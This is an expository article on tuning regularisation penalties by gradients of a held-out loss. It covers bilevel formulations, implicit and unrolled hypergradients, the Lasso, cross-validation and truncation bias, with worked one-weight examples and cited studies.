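# Tuning regularisation strength by gradient on a held-out loss, and whether the held-out signal stays reliable

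## Penalties, held-out data and what a reliable signal means

Regularisation restrains a model during training so that it does better on data it was not trained on. A model such as a neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called weights. A loss function measures how far the model's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples, and training changes the weights to reduce this loss. The most common form of regularisation adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the size of the weights. Practitioners usually choose the strength of this penalty using the loss on held-out data, which are examples that played no part in fitting the weights. They can compare the held-out loss at a handful of strengths, or differentiate it with respect to the strength and adjust the strength in small steps that reduce it.

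Regularisation addresses overfitting. Training examples contain some regularities that hold in general and others that hold only in the sample by accident, and a flexible model picks up both. The textbook Deep Learning with Python gives the example of a word that occurs in 100 film reviews, 54 of them favourable and 46 unfavourable. The difference may well be a fluke, but a model will probably use it. The book also describes an experiment on images of handwritten digits, each made of 784 pixels. Appending 784 columns of random noise to every image removes no information, but accuracy on new images is about one percentage point lower than when the extra columns contain only zeros. Training loss falls even when the labels are shuffled so that there is nothing to learn, so a low training loss is poor evidence that a model has found regularities that hold outside the sample.

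Two penalties on the weights are standard. The squared penalty, also known as L2 regularisation or weight decay, adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss, where λ is the penalty strength. It shrinks large weights the most. The absolute penalty, or L1 regularisation, adds λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values and tends to drive some weights to exactly zero. Dropout adds no term to the loss. Instead, at each training step it sets a random fraction of a layer's outputs to zero, usually between 0.2 and 0.5, so that the network cannot rely on chance combinations of them. When the finished model runs, all outputs are active, and the software scales them by the fraction kept during training (or makes the equivalent correction during training). Like λ, the dropout rate controls how strongly the model is regularised. Both are hyperparameters, which are settings that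 training itself does not adjust. A model can have one λ for all its weights, one for each layer, or even one for each weight.

Minimising the training loss works for choosing the weights but not for choosing λ. The weights fitted at λ = 0 have the lowest training loss by definition, so no weights fitted under a penalty can have a lower one. Including the penalty in the total does not help, because the penalty is never negative and so increasing λ never lowers the minimum total.

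For example, suppose a model has a single weight w, with training loss (w − 3)² and penalty λw². The fitted weight is then 3/(1 + λ), so the training loss is 0 at λ = 0, 1 at λ = 0.5 and 2.25 at λ = 1. If the loss on other examples is (w − 2)², the same three settings give losses of 1, 0 and 0.25 on those examples. The moderate penalty is best there, but we can only find this out by using data from outside the training set.

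### What each set of data may influence

Practitioners therefore split their data into three parts. They use training data to fit the weights, validation data to choose λ, and test data only to measure the finished model. Validation data affect the weights only through λ. For one of its digit-recognition tasks, *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) used 10,000 examples for training, 2,000 for validation and 50,000 for testing. Few projects have enough data for so large a test set. When data are scarce, cross-validation splits them several times, trains on one part of each split, and averages the losses on the parts left out. After choosing λ, practitioners often refit the weights on the training and validation data together.

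Developers need a test set as well as a validation set because each time they change a setting in response to the validation loss, a little information about the validation data passes into the model. Deep Learning with Python calls these information leaks, and describes them as harmless after a single adjustment but serious after many. The validation loss and the test loss are both held-out signals, meaning scores on data that wasn't used to fit the weights, but they differ in whether anybody has acted on them. A developer who adjusts λ in response to the test loss is therefore using the test set as validation data.

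These roles apply equally to reward models and safety classifiers, which both matter for AI safety. A reward model is trained on human preferences, usually people's choices between pairs of answers, to score any answer. Developers then use those scores to train another model, which can inherit the reward model's mistakes. A safety classifier flags harmful inputs or outputs, such as a request for help building a weapon, so that the system around it can block the message or pass it to a human reviewer.

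### The inner and outer problems

Choosing weights and choosing λ are two optimisation problems, one nested inside the other. Write L_train(w) for the training loss at weights w, L_val(w) for the validation loss, and R(w) for the penalty before λ multiplies it. The inner problem fits the weights for a given λ:

w*(λ) = the w that minimises L_train(w) + λR(w)

The outer problem chooses λ by the validation loss of those fitted weights:

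λ* = the λ ≥ 0 that minimises L_val(w*(λ))

Mathematicians call this kind of nested pair a bilevel program. Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues (2018) gave the general formulation in *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning*, using ridge regression, a linear model with a squared penalty, as their example. This is still the standard description. For example, a recent survey by Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, also treats hyperparameter tuning as a bilevel program, with validation as the outer problem and training as the inner one.

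The penalty does not appear in the outer problem because its purpose is to produce good weights, and the size of those weights does not matter after fitting. λ therefore affects the validation loss only through the fitted weights w*(λ), so the derivative of the validation loss with respect to λ, the hypergradient, has to account for how those weights change with λ.

The notation also leaves out two difficulties. First, it is written for an inner problem with a single solution. If several weight settings minimise the penalised training loss equally well, training may settle on one with a needlessly high validation loss, as Franceschi and colleagues point out. Second, the outer problem can have several local minima even when the inner problem has only one minimum, so a downhill search may stop at one that isn't the lowest.

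### Three ways to search

Grid search is the oldest systematic method. One lists a few values for each penalty, trains a model for every combination, and keeps the one with the lowest validation loss. With five values per penalty, two penalties require 25 training runs and ten require almost ten million.

Random search draws the combinations at random instead, and Bergstra and Bengio explained why this is often better. Usually only a few hyperparameters matter much for a given data set, though which ones matter varies between data sets. If only one of two hyperparameters matters, a three-by-three grid tests just three distinct values of it, whereas nine random points test nine. In a harder experiment with 32 hyperparameters, random search matched a combination of expert manual tuning and grid search on four of seven data sets and beat it on one. The advantage depends on most hyperparameters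 being unimportant, however, so it is little help when every weight has its own penalty, since many of those penalties may matter somewhat.

Gradient tuning scales to more penalties than grid or random search because a hypergradient gives the slope of the validation loss with respect to every penalty at once, while a grid point or random draw gives only the loss at that point. Barratt and Sharma (2018) argued in *Optimizing for Generalization in Machine Learning with Cross-Validation Gradients* that, for many common models whose inner problem is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima), computing the gradient takes little more work than computing the loss. Franceschi and colleagues wrote that random search is practical for up to a few dozen hyperparameters, and Bayesian methods, which fit a statistical model to past trials to pick the next, for up to a few hundred. They wrote that with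 gradients, the hyperparameters may outnumber the weights.

Gradient tuning has little advantage over random search when there are few penalties. Barratt and Sharma compared gradient tuning, random search and grid search on synthetic data with 30 training observations and two penalties, one absolute and one squared, allowing each method 100 steps. The test losses were 1.080, 1.084 and 1.207 respectively. A difference of 0.004 on one small problem is no reason to prefer gradients to random search. The case for gradients rests on problems with too many penalties to search any other way, where the validation data also influence the most settings.

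### Origins of the gradient approach

That concern is as old as the method. Barratt and Sharma credit *Design and regularization of neural networks* (Larsen, Hansen and colleagues, 1996) with the first proposal to tune penalty strengths by differentiating the validation loss through the fitted weights. Larsen and colleagues tested the idea on simulated data sets of 60 examples with ten inputs, only three of which affected the output. They divided each data set in half for training and validation, tuned the penalty, refitted on all 60 examples, and compared the result with an unpenalised model fitted to the same 60.

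Tuning a single squared penalty lowered the expected error in 89 per cent of 10,000 data sets. Tuning a separate penalty for each weight by gradient, which took about 20 iterations on average, lowered it in 96 per cent of 5,000 data sets. The two experiments used differently correlated inputs, so the higher percentage does not show that ten penalties are better than one. In both experiments, the average reduction in error was just under 10 per cent, excluding the data sets on which tuning increased the error.

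In the same paper they warned of "overusing the validation set". If each weight has its own penalty, and penalties may be negative, one can often choose them so that the validation loss is as low as the weights can make it. This is in effect training on the validation set without regularisation. Their remedy was to forbid negative penalties. They saw no obvious risk with a single squared penalty.

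Andersen, Larsen and colleagues (*Adaptive Regularization of Neural Classifiers*) extended the scheme to classification networks. Bengio (*Gradient-Based Optimization of Hyperparameters*, 2000) then used second derivatives of the training loss to derive the gradient for training losses in general, and gave an efficient procedure for quadratic ones. These methods were for small models. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (*Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, 2015) extended gradient-based tuning to thousands of hyperparameters by differentiating backwards through the whole of training.

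### What "reliable" can mean

All of these methods rely on the validation loss, which can be reliable in at least three senses: it gives an unbiased estimate for the model finally chosen, it ranks the candidates correctly, or it measures what matters once the model is in use. A validation loss can be unreliable in any one of these senses and still be reliable in the other two.

Bergstra and Bengio note that the validation loss for a λ fixed in advance is an unbiased estimate of the loss on fresh data, provided the validation examples are independent of everything used in training. The estimate is no longer unbiased for a λ chosen because its validation loss was lowest, since that loss was lowest partly by chance. If twenty values of λ are equally good on fresh data, the lowest of their validation losses will on average underestimate the loss on fresh data, even though no better value was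 passed over.

Ranking concerns the order of the candidates, whatever their absolute scores. The winner's score can be reliable even when the ranking is wrong. For example, one candidate may lead by so wide a margin that selecting it adds almost no bias to its score, while noise reverses the order of the two behind it.

When the wrong candidate ranks first on validation data, its score also tends to look too good. In the one-weight example, suppose the expected loss on fresh data is (w − 2.4)². Validation selects λ = 0.5, which gives w = 2 and a validation loss of 0, but the expected loss on fresh data is 0.16. The better choice was λ = 0.25. The same chance variation in the validation data put the wrong candidate first and made its loss too low. Bergstra and Bengio accepted that the order of validation errors need not match the order of test errors. When several candidates were nearly tied,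 they averaged the test scores of all the candidates, weighting each by the probability that it was really the best, instead of reporting only the winner's test score.

Relevance is separate from both accuracy and correct ranking. A validation loss computed on ordinary user messages may be accurate for the chosen safety classifier and rank every candidate correctly on those messages, even though the people the classifier is meant to stop write in ways that no ordinary user does. The validation loss is then a poor proxy (a measurable score used in place of the quality one cares about).

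A test set that nobody has tuned on will reveal a biased validation score. It can reveal a wrong ranking only if someone also scores the rejected candidates on it, and if they then change their choice, the test set has become a second validation set. It cannot show whether the validation data is relevant if both sets come from the same source, because both will be missing the same things.

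## The exact gradient of the validation loss

Gradient tuning requires the slope of the validation loss with respect to λ, with the weights refitted as λ changes. Training once at λ and again at a slightly larger value, then comparing the validation losses, gives an estimate of this slope. With a thousand penalties, however, this would take a thousand extra training runs for every step of the search. Implicit differentiation obtains all the slopes from one trained model, using the fact that the gradient of the penalised training loss is zero at the fitted weights for every λ.

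### Deriving the hypergradient

Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019), in *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, split the hypergradient into a direct and an indirect term. The direct term is the effect of λ on the validation loss with the weights held fixed, and the indirect term is the effect that passes through the weights. The penalty is not part of the validation loss, so the direct term is always zero. In some other nested problems, such as training two networks against each other, one can make progress by following the direct term alone. Here that would leave λ where it started. The whole hypergradient is therefore

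dL_val/dλ = ∇L_val(w*)ᵀ · dw*/dλ

Here ∇L_val(w*) lists the slope of the validation loss with respect to each weight, and dw*/dλ lists how fast each fitted weight changes as λ increases. The ᵀ means we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the products. Standard software computes the first list easily, but the second is harder because training produces a set of weights, not a formula for how they depend on λ.

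Take the squared penalty in the form ½λ|w|², where |w|² is the sum of the squared weights and the ½ only keeps the algebra tidy. At the fitted weights,

∇L_train(w*) + λw* = 0

As λ changes, w* changes in such a way that this equation stays true. The left-hand side is therefore constant, and its derivative with respect to λ is also zero:

H · dw*/dλ + λ · dw*/dλ + w* = 0

H is the Hessian of the unpenalised training loss, a table of second derivatives that records how the slope for each weight changes as any of the weights changes. The other two terms come from applying the product rule to λw*. Solving for dw*/dλ gives

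dw*/dλ = −(H + λI)⁻¹ w*

where I is the identity matrix, so that λI adds λ to the curvature in every direction. Substituting this into the first equation gives the hypergradient:

dL_val/dλ = −∇L_val(w*)ᵀ (H + λI)⁻¹ w*

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Raising λ slightly adds a pull towards zero on each weight, proportional to the weight's size, and w* measures this pull. The factor (H + λI)⁻¹ converts the pull into movement. The weights move little in directions where the training loss is sharply curved, because a small movement balances the pull, and much further where it is nearly flat. The factor also accounts for interactions between weights, since shrinking one can cause training to enlarge another. ∇L_val then converts the movement into a change in the validation loss. The minus sign appears because the pull is towards zero.

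The same calculation works when every weight has its own penalty, if λI is replaced with a diagonal matrix Λ of the penalties. Solving one linear system for v = (H + Λ)⁻¹∇L_val gives the hypergradients for all the penalties, since the hypergradient for the penalty on weight j is −v_j w_j. The number of operations needed to invert the matrix exactly grows with the cube of the number of weights, so large networks need approximations.

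### One weight, worked through

Let the training loss be ½(w − 3)², the penalty ½λw² and the validation loss ½(w − 2)². These are the losses of the earlier one-weight example, all halved, so the fitted weight is still 3/(1 + λ). The curvature H is 1 and the slope of the validation loss is w − 2, so the formula becomes

dL_val/dλ = −(w − 2) · w/(1 + λ)

At λ = 0 the fitted weight is 3 and the hypergradient is −3. Refitting at λ = 0.01 confirms this: the validation loss falls from 0.5 to 0.4707, an average slope of −2.93 over that short interval. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 subtracts 0.1 times the hypergradient from λ at each step:

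| λ | Fitted weight | Validation loss | Hypergradient | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.500 | −3.00 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 2.31 | 0.047 | −0.55 | 0.35 |
| 0.35 | 2.21 | 0.023 | −0.35 | 0.39 |
| 0.39 | 2.16 | 0.013 | −0.25 | 0.41 |

The search approaches λ = 0.5, where the fitted weight is 2 and the hypergradient is zero. The first step removes nine tenths of the validation loss, but near the optimum each step covers only about 18 per cent of the remaining distance. The result is exact only for this validation set, and noise may have shifted its target of 2.

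### Why practitioners tune log λ

A larger step size does not fix the slow progress. With a step size of 1, the first step goes from λ = 0 to λ = 3, well past the optimum, where the hypergradient is only 0.23. The validation loss is almost flat at larger λ. At λ = 9 the hypergradient is 0.051, so one update with a step size of 0.1 changes λ by about 0.005.

Most practitioners therefore tune the logarithm of λ. By the chain rule, the slope with respect to log λ is λ times the slope with respect to λ. At λ = 9 it is 0.46, and a gradient step in log λ with step size 0.1 lowers λ to 8.6, about 80 times as far as before. Equal steps in log λ multiply λ by equal factors, which suits λ because its plausible values span several orders of magnitude. People who use grid search usually space their values the same way.

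The logarithm also keeps λ positive after every step. Without it, if the validation loss in the example were ½(w − 4)², the hypergradient at λ = 0 would be +3, and the first step would take λ to −0.3, a negative penalty that favours large weights. Barratt and Sharma dealt with this by moving any out-of-range value back to the nearest permitted one after each step. In *Implicit differentiation of Lasso-type models for hyperparameter optimization*, Bertrand, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2020) give positivity as one reason for using the logarithm, along with better scaling when the search adjusts its step size.

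A search over log λ can't start at λ = 0, and it moves very slowly from a tiny λ because the slope there is so small. At λ = 0.001, the slope with respect to log λ is only −0.003. The starting point and the rule for step sizes therefore both matter. Bertrand, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Differentiation for Fast Hyperparameter Selection in Non-Smooth Convex Learning*, found that Adam, a popular optimiser, needed careful adjustment for every experiment and that another standard method did not always converge. They settled on steps of fixed length regardless of the slope, and switched to smaller, ordinary gradient steps once a step had raised the validation loss.

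### What the derivation assumes

Lorraine and colleagues list the conditions for the formula. The validation loss must be differentiable, which excludes accuracy. As the weights change slightly, the number of correct answers stays constant and then jumps, so developers tune on a smooth substitute such as the logistic loss. The hyperparameter must be continuous and must change where the minimum of the training loss lies. The formula therefore does not apply to a learning rate, which affects how training reaches a minimum but not where that minimum is.

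The derivation also assumes that the training gradient is exactly zero, but practitioners rarely solve the inner problem exactly, as Dong points out. Suppose that training in the one-weight example starts at w = 0 and stops at w = 1.95 after ten gradient steps of size 0.1 at λ = 0. The formula then gives 0.09 instead of −3, so the search would try to lower λ, even though raising it would reduce the fully trained model's validation loss. The value 0.09 is also wrong for a model that always trains for ten steps, for which the slope is 0.04.

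Small errors do much less harm. If training stops at w = 2.99 instead of 3, the formula gives −2.96. Fabian Pedregosa proved in 2016 that approximate solutions are good enough for smooth penalties, and Bertrand and colleagues extended the result to penalties with kinks. If the errors in the fitted weights and in the linear system are both at most ε, the error in the hypergradient is of order ε. Training can therefore be rough at first and more precise as λ settles. Bertrand and colleagues did this, tightening the tolerance from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶. However, most software stops training according to how close the training loss is to its minimum, which does not directly bound the error in the weights.

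The matrix H + λI must also be invertible. At a minimum of the penalised training loss, this means that the loss curves upwards in every direction. If some direction is flat, the formula in effect divides by zero. With a convex training loss and a squared penalty, any positive λ is enough, because it adds λ to a curvature that is never negative. Strict convexity is not quite enough, although *Learning Regularization Functionals for Inverse Problems* (2025) lists it as a sufficient condition. The function w⁴, for example, is strictly convex but has no curvature at its minimum. The paper's other condition, a nondegenerate local minimum, is sufficient, and it can hold even in a neural network whose training loss is not convex.

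Even then, the implicit function theorem, on which the derivation rests, guarantees only that the fitted weights vary smoothly with λ near its current value. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) illustrates this with the unit circle, x² + θ² = 1. Near a point on the upper half, x = √(1 − θ²) is a smooth function of θ, but the function ends at θ = 1, where its slope becomes infinite. Similarly, a large step in λ may lead training to a different minimum from the one for which the gradient was computed.

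### When several sets of weights fit equally well

A training loss with flat directions often has many minimisers, and then there is no single w* to differentiate. Suppose two inputs, with weights a and b, are identical in every training example, and the training loss is ½(a + b − 3)². At λ = 0, any weights that add up to 3 fit perfectly. Suppose also the second input is always zero in the validation data, so that the validation loss is ½(a − 2)². Then (2, 1) has a validation loss of 0 and (−10, 13) has a validation loss of 72, although both fit the training data perfectly.

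When several fits are equally good, the optimistic version of the problem assumes that training returns the one with the lowest validation loss, and the pessimistic version assumes the highest. In the example, the optimistic version selects λ = 0, with a validation loss of 0, but gradient descent starting from zero would return a = b = 1.5, with a loss of 0.125. The pessimistic version rules out λ = 0 because the validation loss of the equally good fits has no upper limit there. Any positive λ makes the fit unique, with a = b = 3/(2 + λ), so the pessimistic version selects the smallest positive λ available. The resulting loss is just above 0.125, close to what gradient descent would give at λ = 0.

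Most theory avoids the problem by assuming that the training loss is strongly convex, so that it has only one minimiser. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) relaxes this assumption to convex training losses that are well behaved near the relevant minimisers, and takes the optimistic view.

Apaydin Ustun, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Tuning Through Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization*, argued that optimism is risky when data are scarce. They tuned linear classifiers with ten validation examples and small training sets of various sizes, and averaged test accuracy over ten random splits. With five training examples, the optimistic classifiers were barely better than guessing. The pessimistic ones were clearly more accurate, and their accuracy varied less from split to split. The pessimistic version requires more computation because it adds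 a third optimisation problem inside the other two. They could solve it fully for linear classifiers, but for a deep network they applied it only to a linear classifier that took the network's features as input.

Large neural networks usually have far more weights than they need, and their minimisers can form connected surfaces. In *Select-then-differentiate*, Masiha, Shen and colleagues (2026) proved that, under certain conditions, the hypergradient still exists if a single point on the surface has the lowest validation loss. The formula then uses a pseudoinverse, which inverts the curvature across the surface and ignores the flat directions along it. If two points tie, a tiny change in the hyperparameter can switch the selection from one to the other, and the optimistic validation loss has a kink. They constructed a smooth example with infinitely many such kinks in an arbitrarily small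 interval. The theory also requires the surface to keep the same dimension, so it does not cover the example of a and b, where a line of minimisers shrinks to a point as soon as λ is positive.

Their method draws several sets of weights with low training loss, keeps the one with the lowest validation loss, and differentiates there. A simplified version, used to choose how heavily to weight each source of training data for language models, had the best scores on two mathematics benchmarks for all four models they tested. Those experiments did not tune penalties. The selection step also lets the validation data affect the weights directly, not only through λ. The results of Apaydin Ustun and colleagues suggest this is dangerous when the validation set is small.

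### The Lasso: differentiating around a kink

The derivation so far needs a smooth penalty, but the absolute penalty has a kink at zero. Linear regression with this penalty, known as the Lasso, sets many weights to exactly zero, where the zero-gradient condition does not hold.

For a single weight w with training loss ½(w − 3)² and penalty λ|w|, the fitted weight is 3 − λ for λ below 3 and zero from then on. Its derivative with respect to λ is −1 in the first range and 0 in the second. With the same validation loss as before, ½(w − 2)², the hypergradient is λ − 1 below λ = 3, and the best λ is 1. Above λ = 3 the hypergradient is exactly zero, so a gradient search that starts at λ = 5 never moves, even though the validation loss there is 2.

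With many weights, each one is in one of these two situations. A weight at zero normally stays there when λ changes slightly, so its derivative is zero. The non-zero weights are away from the kink, and ordinary differentiation applies to them. Let S be the set of non-zero weights and H_S the part of the Hessian that concerns them. Then

dw*_S/dλ = −H_S⁻¹ sign(w*_S)

and all other derivatives are zero. The sign replaces the weight itself because the absolute penalty pulls on every non-zero weight equally hard, whatever its size. The λI term is missing because the absolute penalty has no curvature. The formula fails only at values of λ where a weight is just about to leave zero or reach it.

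To prove this, Bertrand and colleagues started from the algorithm that fits the Lasso. Each update takes a gradient step on a weight, then moves it a fixed distance towards zero, stopping at zero if it would cross. At the solution the update changes nothing, and this condition can replace the zero-gradient condition because it is differentiable almost everywhere. For the combination of an absolute and a squared penalty, Barratt and Sharma instead split each weight into a positive and a negative part, which removes the kink but doubles the number of variables.

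Restricting the calculation to non-zero weights also reduces the computation. If only 100 of a model's 20,000 weights are non-zero, the linear system to solve has size 100. The derivative depends only on which weights are non-zero and on their signs, so it is exact once training has identified these, even if the weights' values are still slightly off. The hypergradient is not yet exact at that point, because the slope of the validation loss depends on the values.

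There can still be several solutions, for instance when two inputs are identical. The fitted weights may then jump as λ changes, and only gradient-free searches remain valid. If the inputs come from a continuous distribution, there is almost never more than one solution, and Bertrand and colleagues did not have this problem in their experiments.

They also compared gradient tuning with grid search. For the Lasso, the grid had 100 values of λ, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from the smallest λ at which all weights are zero down to one ten-thousandth of it. Gradient tuning started at one hundredth of the largest grid value. It found the best λ sooner than the other methods on every data set and needed only five iterations. An iteration takes more computation than a grid point because it requires solving the linear system as well as training the model, but the extra computation is small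 when few weights are non-zero.

The advantage was less clear in the 2020 paper. In simulations where every method had 50 evaluations, Bertrand and colleagues described their best gradient method's running time as competitive with grid search. On a real data set of news articles, plain implicit differentiation was slower than grid search. The linear system was ill-conditioned, meaning that small errors in it cause large errors in its solution, and the standard solver converged very slowly. To fix this, they differentiated the Lasso algorithm's update and repeated that calculation on the non-zero weights until the derivatives stopped changing.

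Gradient tuning helped most when there were many penalties to tune. In their 2022 paper, Bertrand and colleagues gave each class its own absolute penalty. With ten classes, random search and a Bayesian method reached validation losses as low as gradient tuning did. With 53 classes and with 1,000, those two methods failed, and gradient tuning led to significantly better accuracy. But on the same data, separate penalties did not significantly improve test accuracy over a single penalty shared by all classes. Bertrand and colleagues suggested that the model might not suit the data, or that the search had stopped at a poor local minimum.

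### Gradients of the cross-validation loss

The formula carries over to cross-validation with little change. Each split has its own fitted weights, but all the splits share the same λ, so the gradient of the averaged loss is the average of the splits' hypergradients. Another option, used by Bertrand and colleagues, is to join the weights from all the splits into one long list and treat cross-validation as an ordinary inner and outer problem. The splits don't interact, so separate processors can handle them.

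The one-weight example shows how much the choice of split can matter. Suppose the targets 3 and 2 come from two halves of a data set, and we swap their roles. Training on the second half gives w = 2/(1 + λ), and the validation loss is now ½(w − 3)². Its hypergradient at λ = 0 is +2, and the loss is lowest with no penalty. The average hypergradient at λ = 0 over the two splits is −0.5, compared with −3 for the first split alone. The cross-validation loss is lowest at λ = 1/12 (about 0.08), whereas the loss on the first split alone is lowest at λ = 0.5.

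Barratt and Sharma proposed drawing the splits at random and recommended using 16 to 128 of them, because averaging over more splits reduces the variance of the result. In their experiment with 30 observations, they used 128 splits, each with 28 observations for training and two for validation. Each step of the search then requires 128 fits, which is practical for a small linear model but not for a large network.

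## Approximate gradients for large models

The exact formula requires solving a linear system whose matrix, the Hessian, has one row and one column per weight. Lorraine and colleagues tuned a language model with 13 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, yet its Hessian would fill about 700 terabytes. Methods for large models avoid building this matrix. Some differentiate through the training steps, some estimate the solution of the linear system from a few quick calculations, and others train a second network to predict how the weights respond to λ.

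### Differentiating through the training steps

Unrolled differentiation treats training as one long calculation and applies the chain rule to it. With a squared penalty and gradient descent of step size α, each training step is

w_{t+1} = w_t − α(∇L_train(w_t) + λw_t)

Differentiating both sides with respect to λ gives

dw_{t+1}/dλ = (I − α(H + λI)) · dw_t/dλ − αw_t

The last term is the extra pull towards zero from a slightly larger λ at this step. The first term carries forward the effect of all earlier steps, reduced because training partly undoes any displacement of the weights.

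In the earlier one-weight example, the training loss is ½(w − 3)², the validation loss is ½(w − 2)² and λ = 0. If training starts at w = 0 with a step size of 0.5, the unrolled hypergradient is −0.19 after two steps, −1.68 after four and −2.96 after ten, and it approaches the exact formula's value of −3. Each value is correct for a model that stops training at that step, so unrolling can also tune a learning rate, which the implicit formula cannot.

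Software can apply the chain rule forwards or backwards through the training steps. The forward method updates dw_t/dλ alongside the weights, which takes one extra copy of the weights for each penalty, and the time grows with the number of penalties. For a single λ, this method is exact and takes fairly little computation. The backward method starts from the validation loss and computes the hypergradients for all penalties at once, but it needs the weights from every step. For a model with a billion weights at four bytes each, storing the weights from 10,000 steps takes 40 terabytes.

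Checkpointing reduces this by saving only some of the steps and recomputing the others when the backward pass reaches them. With every hundredth step saved, the example needs about 0.8 terabytes, and the computing time roughly doubles.

### Keeping only the last steps

Truncated unrolling goes back through only the last K steps and ignores the rest, so it stores K copies of the weights. Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*, worked out when this is safe. If the curvature of the training loss is at least c in every direction, the error is at most a constant times

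(1 − αc)^K / (αc)

The error shrinks exponentially as K grows because later training steps pull the weights back towards the minimum, erasing the influence of earlier ones. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* gives the same bound and presents truncation as a compromise between full unrolling and the implicit formula. Shaban and colleagues found in experiments that a few steps often did about as well as full unrolling in half the computing time.

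However, the bound is weak when αc is small. Training is stable only if α is small enough for the most sharply curved direction, so αc is tiny whenever another direction is nearly flat. *Memory-Efficient Gradient Unrolling for Large-Scale Bi-level Optimization* (2024) warns that the error is significant in large problems, where memory allows only a small K.

*Scalable Gradient-Based Tuning of Continuous Regularization Hyperparameters* (Luketina, Berglund and colleagues, 2015) uses the extreme case, K = 1. It alternates ordinary training steps with updates to the penalties, and computes the hypergradient from only the latest training step. For a squared penalty, the estimate is −α∇L_valᵀw, which needs no second derivatives. The update raises λ if shrinking all the weights by the same small fraction would lower the validation loss.

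Luketina and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits and house numbers. It helped most when the starting penalties were far from the best values. They cautioned that the penalties could overfit the validation set, and that the settings with the lowest validation loss might not give the fewest classification errors.

### The Neumann series

Lorraine and colleagues kept more terms without storing more weights. Their method rests on the geometric series: 1 + r + r² + … equals 1/(1 − r) when r is between −1 and 1. For a single curvature h, setting r = 1 − αh and multiplying by α gives 1/h, which is the inverse that the implicit formula needs. The version for matrices is the Neumann series:

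(H + λI)⁻¹ = α(I + M + M² + …), where M = I − α(H + λI)

The Neumann series for the inverse Hessian, with step size α, converges if α is less than 2 divided by the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. Each extra term takes one multiplication of the Hessian by a vector, which standard software can do without building the Hessian. Memory use stays at a few copies of the weights, regardless of the number of terms.

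K terms of this series equal K unrolled steps if the weights have converged. To see this, take K more training steps from the fitted weights w*. The training gradient is zero there, so the weights stay where they are, but their derivative with respect to λ still builds up. Truncation ignores everything before these steps, so the derivative starts at zero. By the recurrence above, it is −αw* after one step, −α(I + M)w* after two, and after K steps

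−α(I + M + … + M^(K−1))w*

This is the first K terms of the Neumann series applied to w*, with the minus sign from the implicit formula. The one-step method sets K = 1, which replaces the inverse with α times the identity matrix.

The two methods differ when training has not converged. Truncated unrolling differentiates through the steps that training took, while the Neumann series evaluates every step at the current weights. *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (Clarke, Oldewage and Hernández-Lobato, 2021) notes that each additional term in the series is then more biased, because it approximates an earlier step, when the weights were further from their current values.

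The difference between these methods can be small in practice. Lorraine and colleagues tuned a network that distorts training images to make an image classifier more robust. Test accuracy was 92.6 per cent without tuning, 94.1 per cent with the one-step method, 94.6 per cent with three Neumann terms and 94.7 per cent with three unrolled steps.

### How truncation can reverse the sign

A truncated gradient can point the wrong way. Suppose a model has two weights that do not interact, with training curvatures of 1 and 0.01, and both fitted weights are 1. The slopes of the validation loss are −0.5 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second, so the validation loss would fall if the first weight grew or the second shrank. One λ close to zero applies to both. The exact hypergradient is

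−(−0.5 × 1/1 + 0.1 × 1/0.01) = 0.5 − 10 = −9.5

so the search should raise λ. The second weight dominates because its training loss is nearly flat, which lets a small penalty move it a hundred times as far as the first.

With a step size of 1, the first weight responds fully in a single step and contributes its whole +0.5 at once. The second contributes −0.1 in the first step and slightly less in each step after that:

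| Terms or steps | Estimated hypergradient | Effect on λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.40 | lowers it |
| 5 | +0.01 | lowers it |
| 6 | −0.09 | raises it |
| 100 | −5.84 | raises it |
| Exact | −9.50 | raises it |

The estimate has the right sign only from the sixth term onward, and it comes within one per cent of the exact value only after 464 terms. The error bound guarantees the right sign only from 202 terms. A larger λ would speed up convergence because it adds to both curvatures.

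Shaban and colleagues proved that even one step gives a direction that lowers the validation loss, if the step size is small enough and training runs for long enough. But their proof requires at least as many penalties as weights, so it does not cover a shared λ. If each weight in the example has its own penalty, the exact hypergradients are +0.5 and −10, and the one-step estimates are +0.5 and −0.1. Both estimates have the right sign, but the second is far too small. With a shared λ, the two are added together, so the exact hypergradient is −9.5 and the one-step estimate is +0.4, which has the wrong sign. Shaban and colleagues conjectured that they could relax the condition for more than one step, but it cannot be dropped entirely, since two to five steps also give the wrong sign here.

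*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar failure with learning rates. Tuning them on the loss a short way into future training favours small values, which quickly reduce the noise in training but slow progress along flat directions. Even when tuned on the loss 100 steps ahead, the learning rates were too small by several orders of magnitude.

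Randomness can remove this bias. *Memory-Efficient Gradient Unrolling for Large-Scale Bi-level Optimization* applies the chain rule forwards along a few random combinations of the hyperparameters instead of along each hyperparameter separately, which gives the correct hypergradient on average. Another option is to stop the series at a random point and scale up the later terms to compensate for how rarely the calculation reaches them. *Efficient Optimization of Loops and Limits with Randomized Telescoping Sums* (2019) describes how Tallec and Ollivier earlier used this idea to correct truncated differentiation. Both methods replace bias with noise, so a single estimate can still have the wrong sign.

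### Conjugate gradient and learned responses

Conjugate gradient is a standard way to solve large linear systems. Like the Neumann series, it needs only products of the Hessian with vectors, but each step preserves the progress of earlier ones. If the largest curvature is κ times the smallest, Shaban and colleagues give the error after K steps as of order (1 − 1/√κ)^K, compared with (1 − 1/κ)^K for truncated unrolling. In the two-weight example κ is 100, so these factors are 0.9 and 0.99 per step. The first conjugate gradient step gives +0.42, which also has the wrong sign, but the second gives the exact value, −9.5, because there are only two curvatures.

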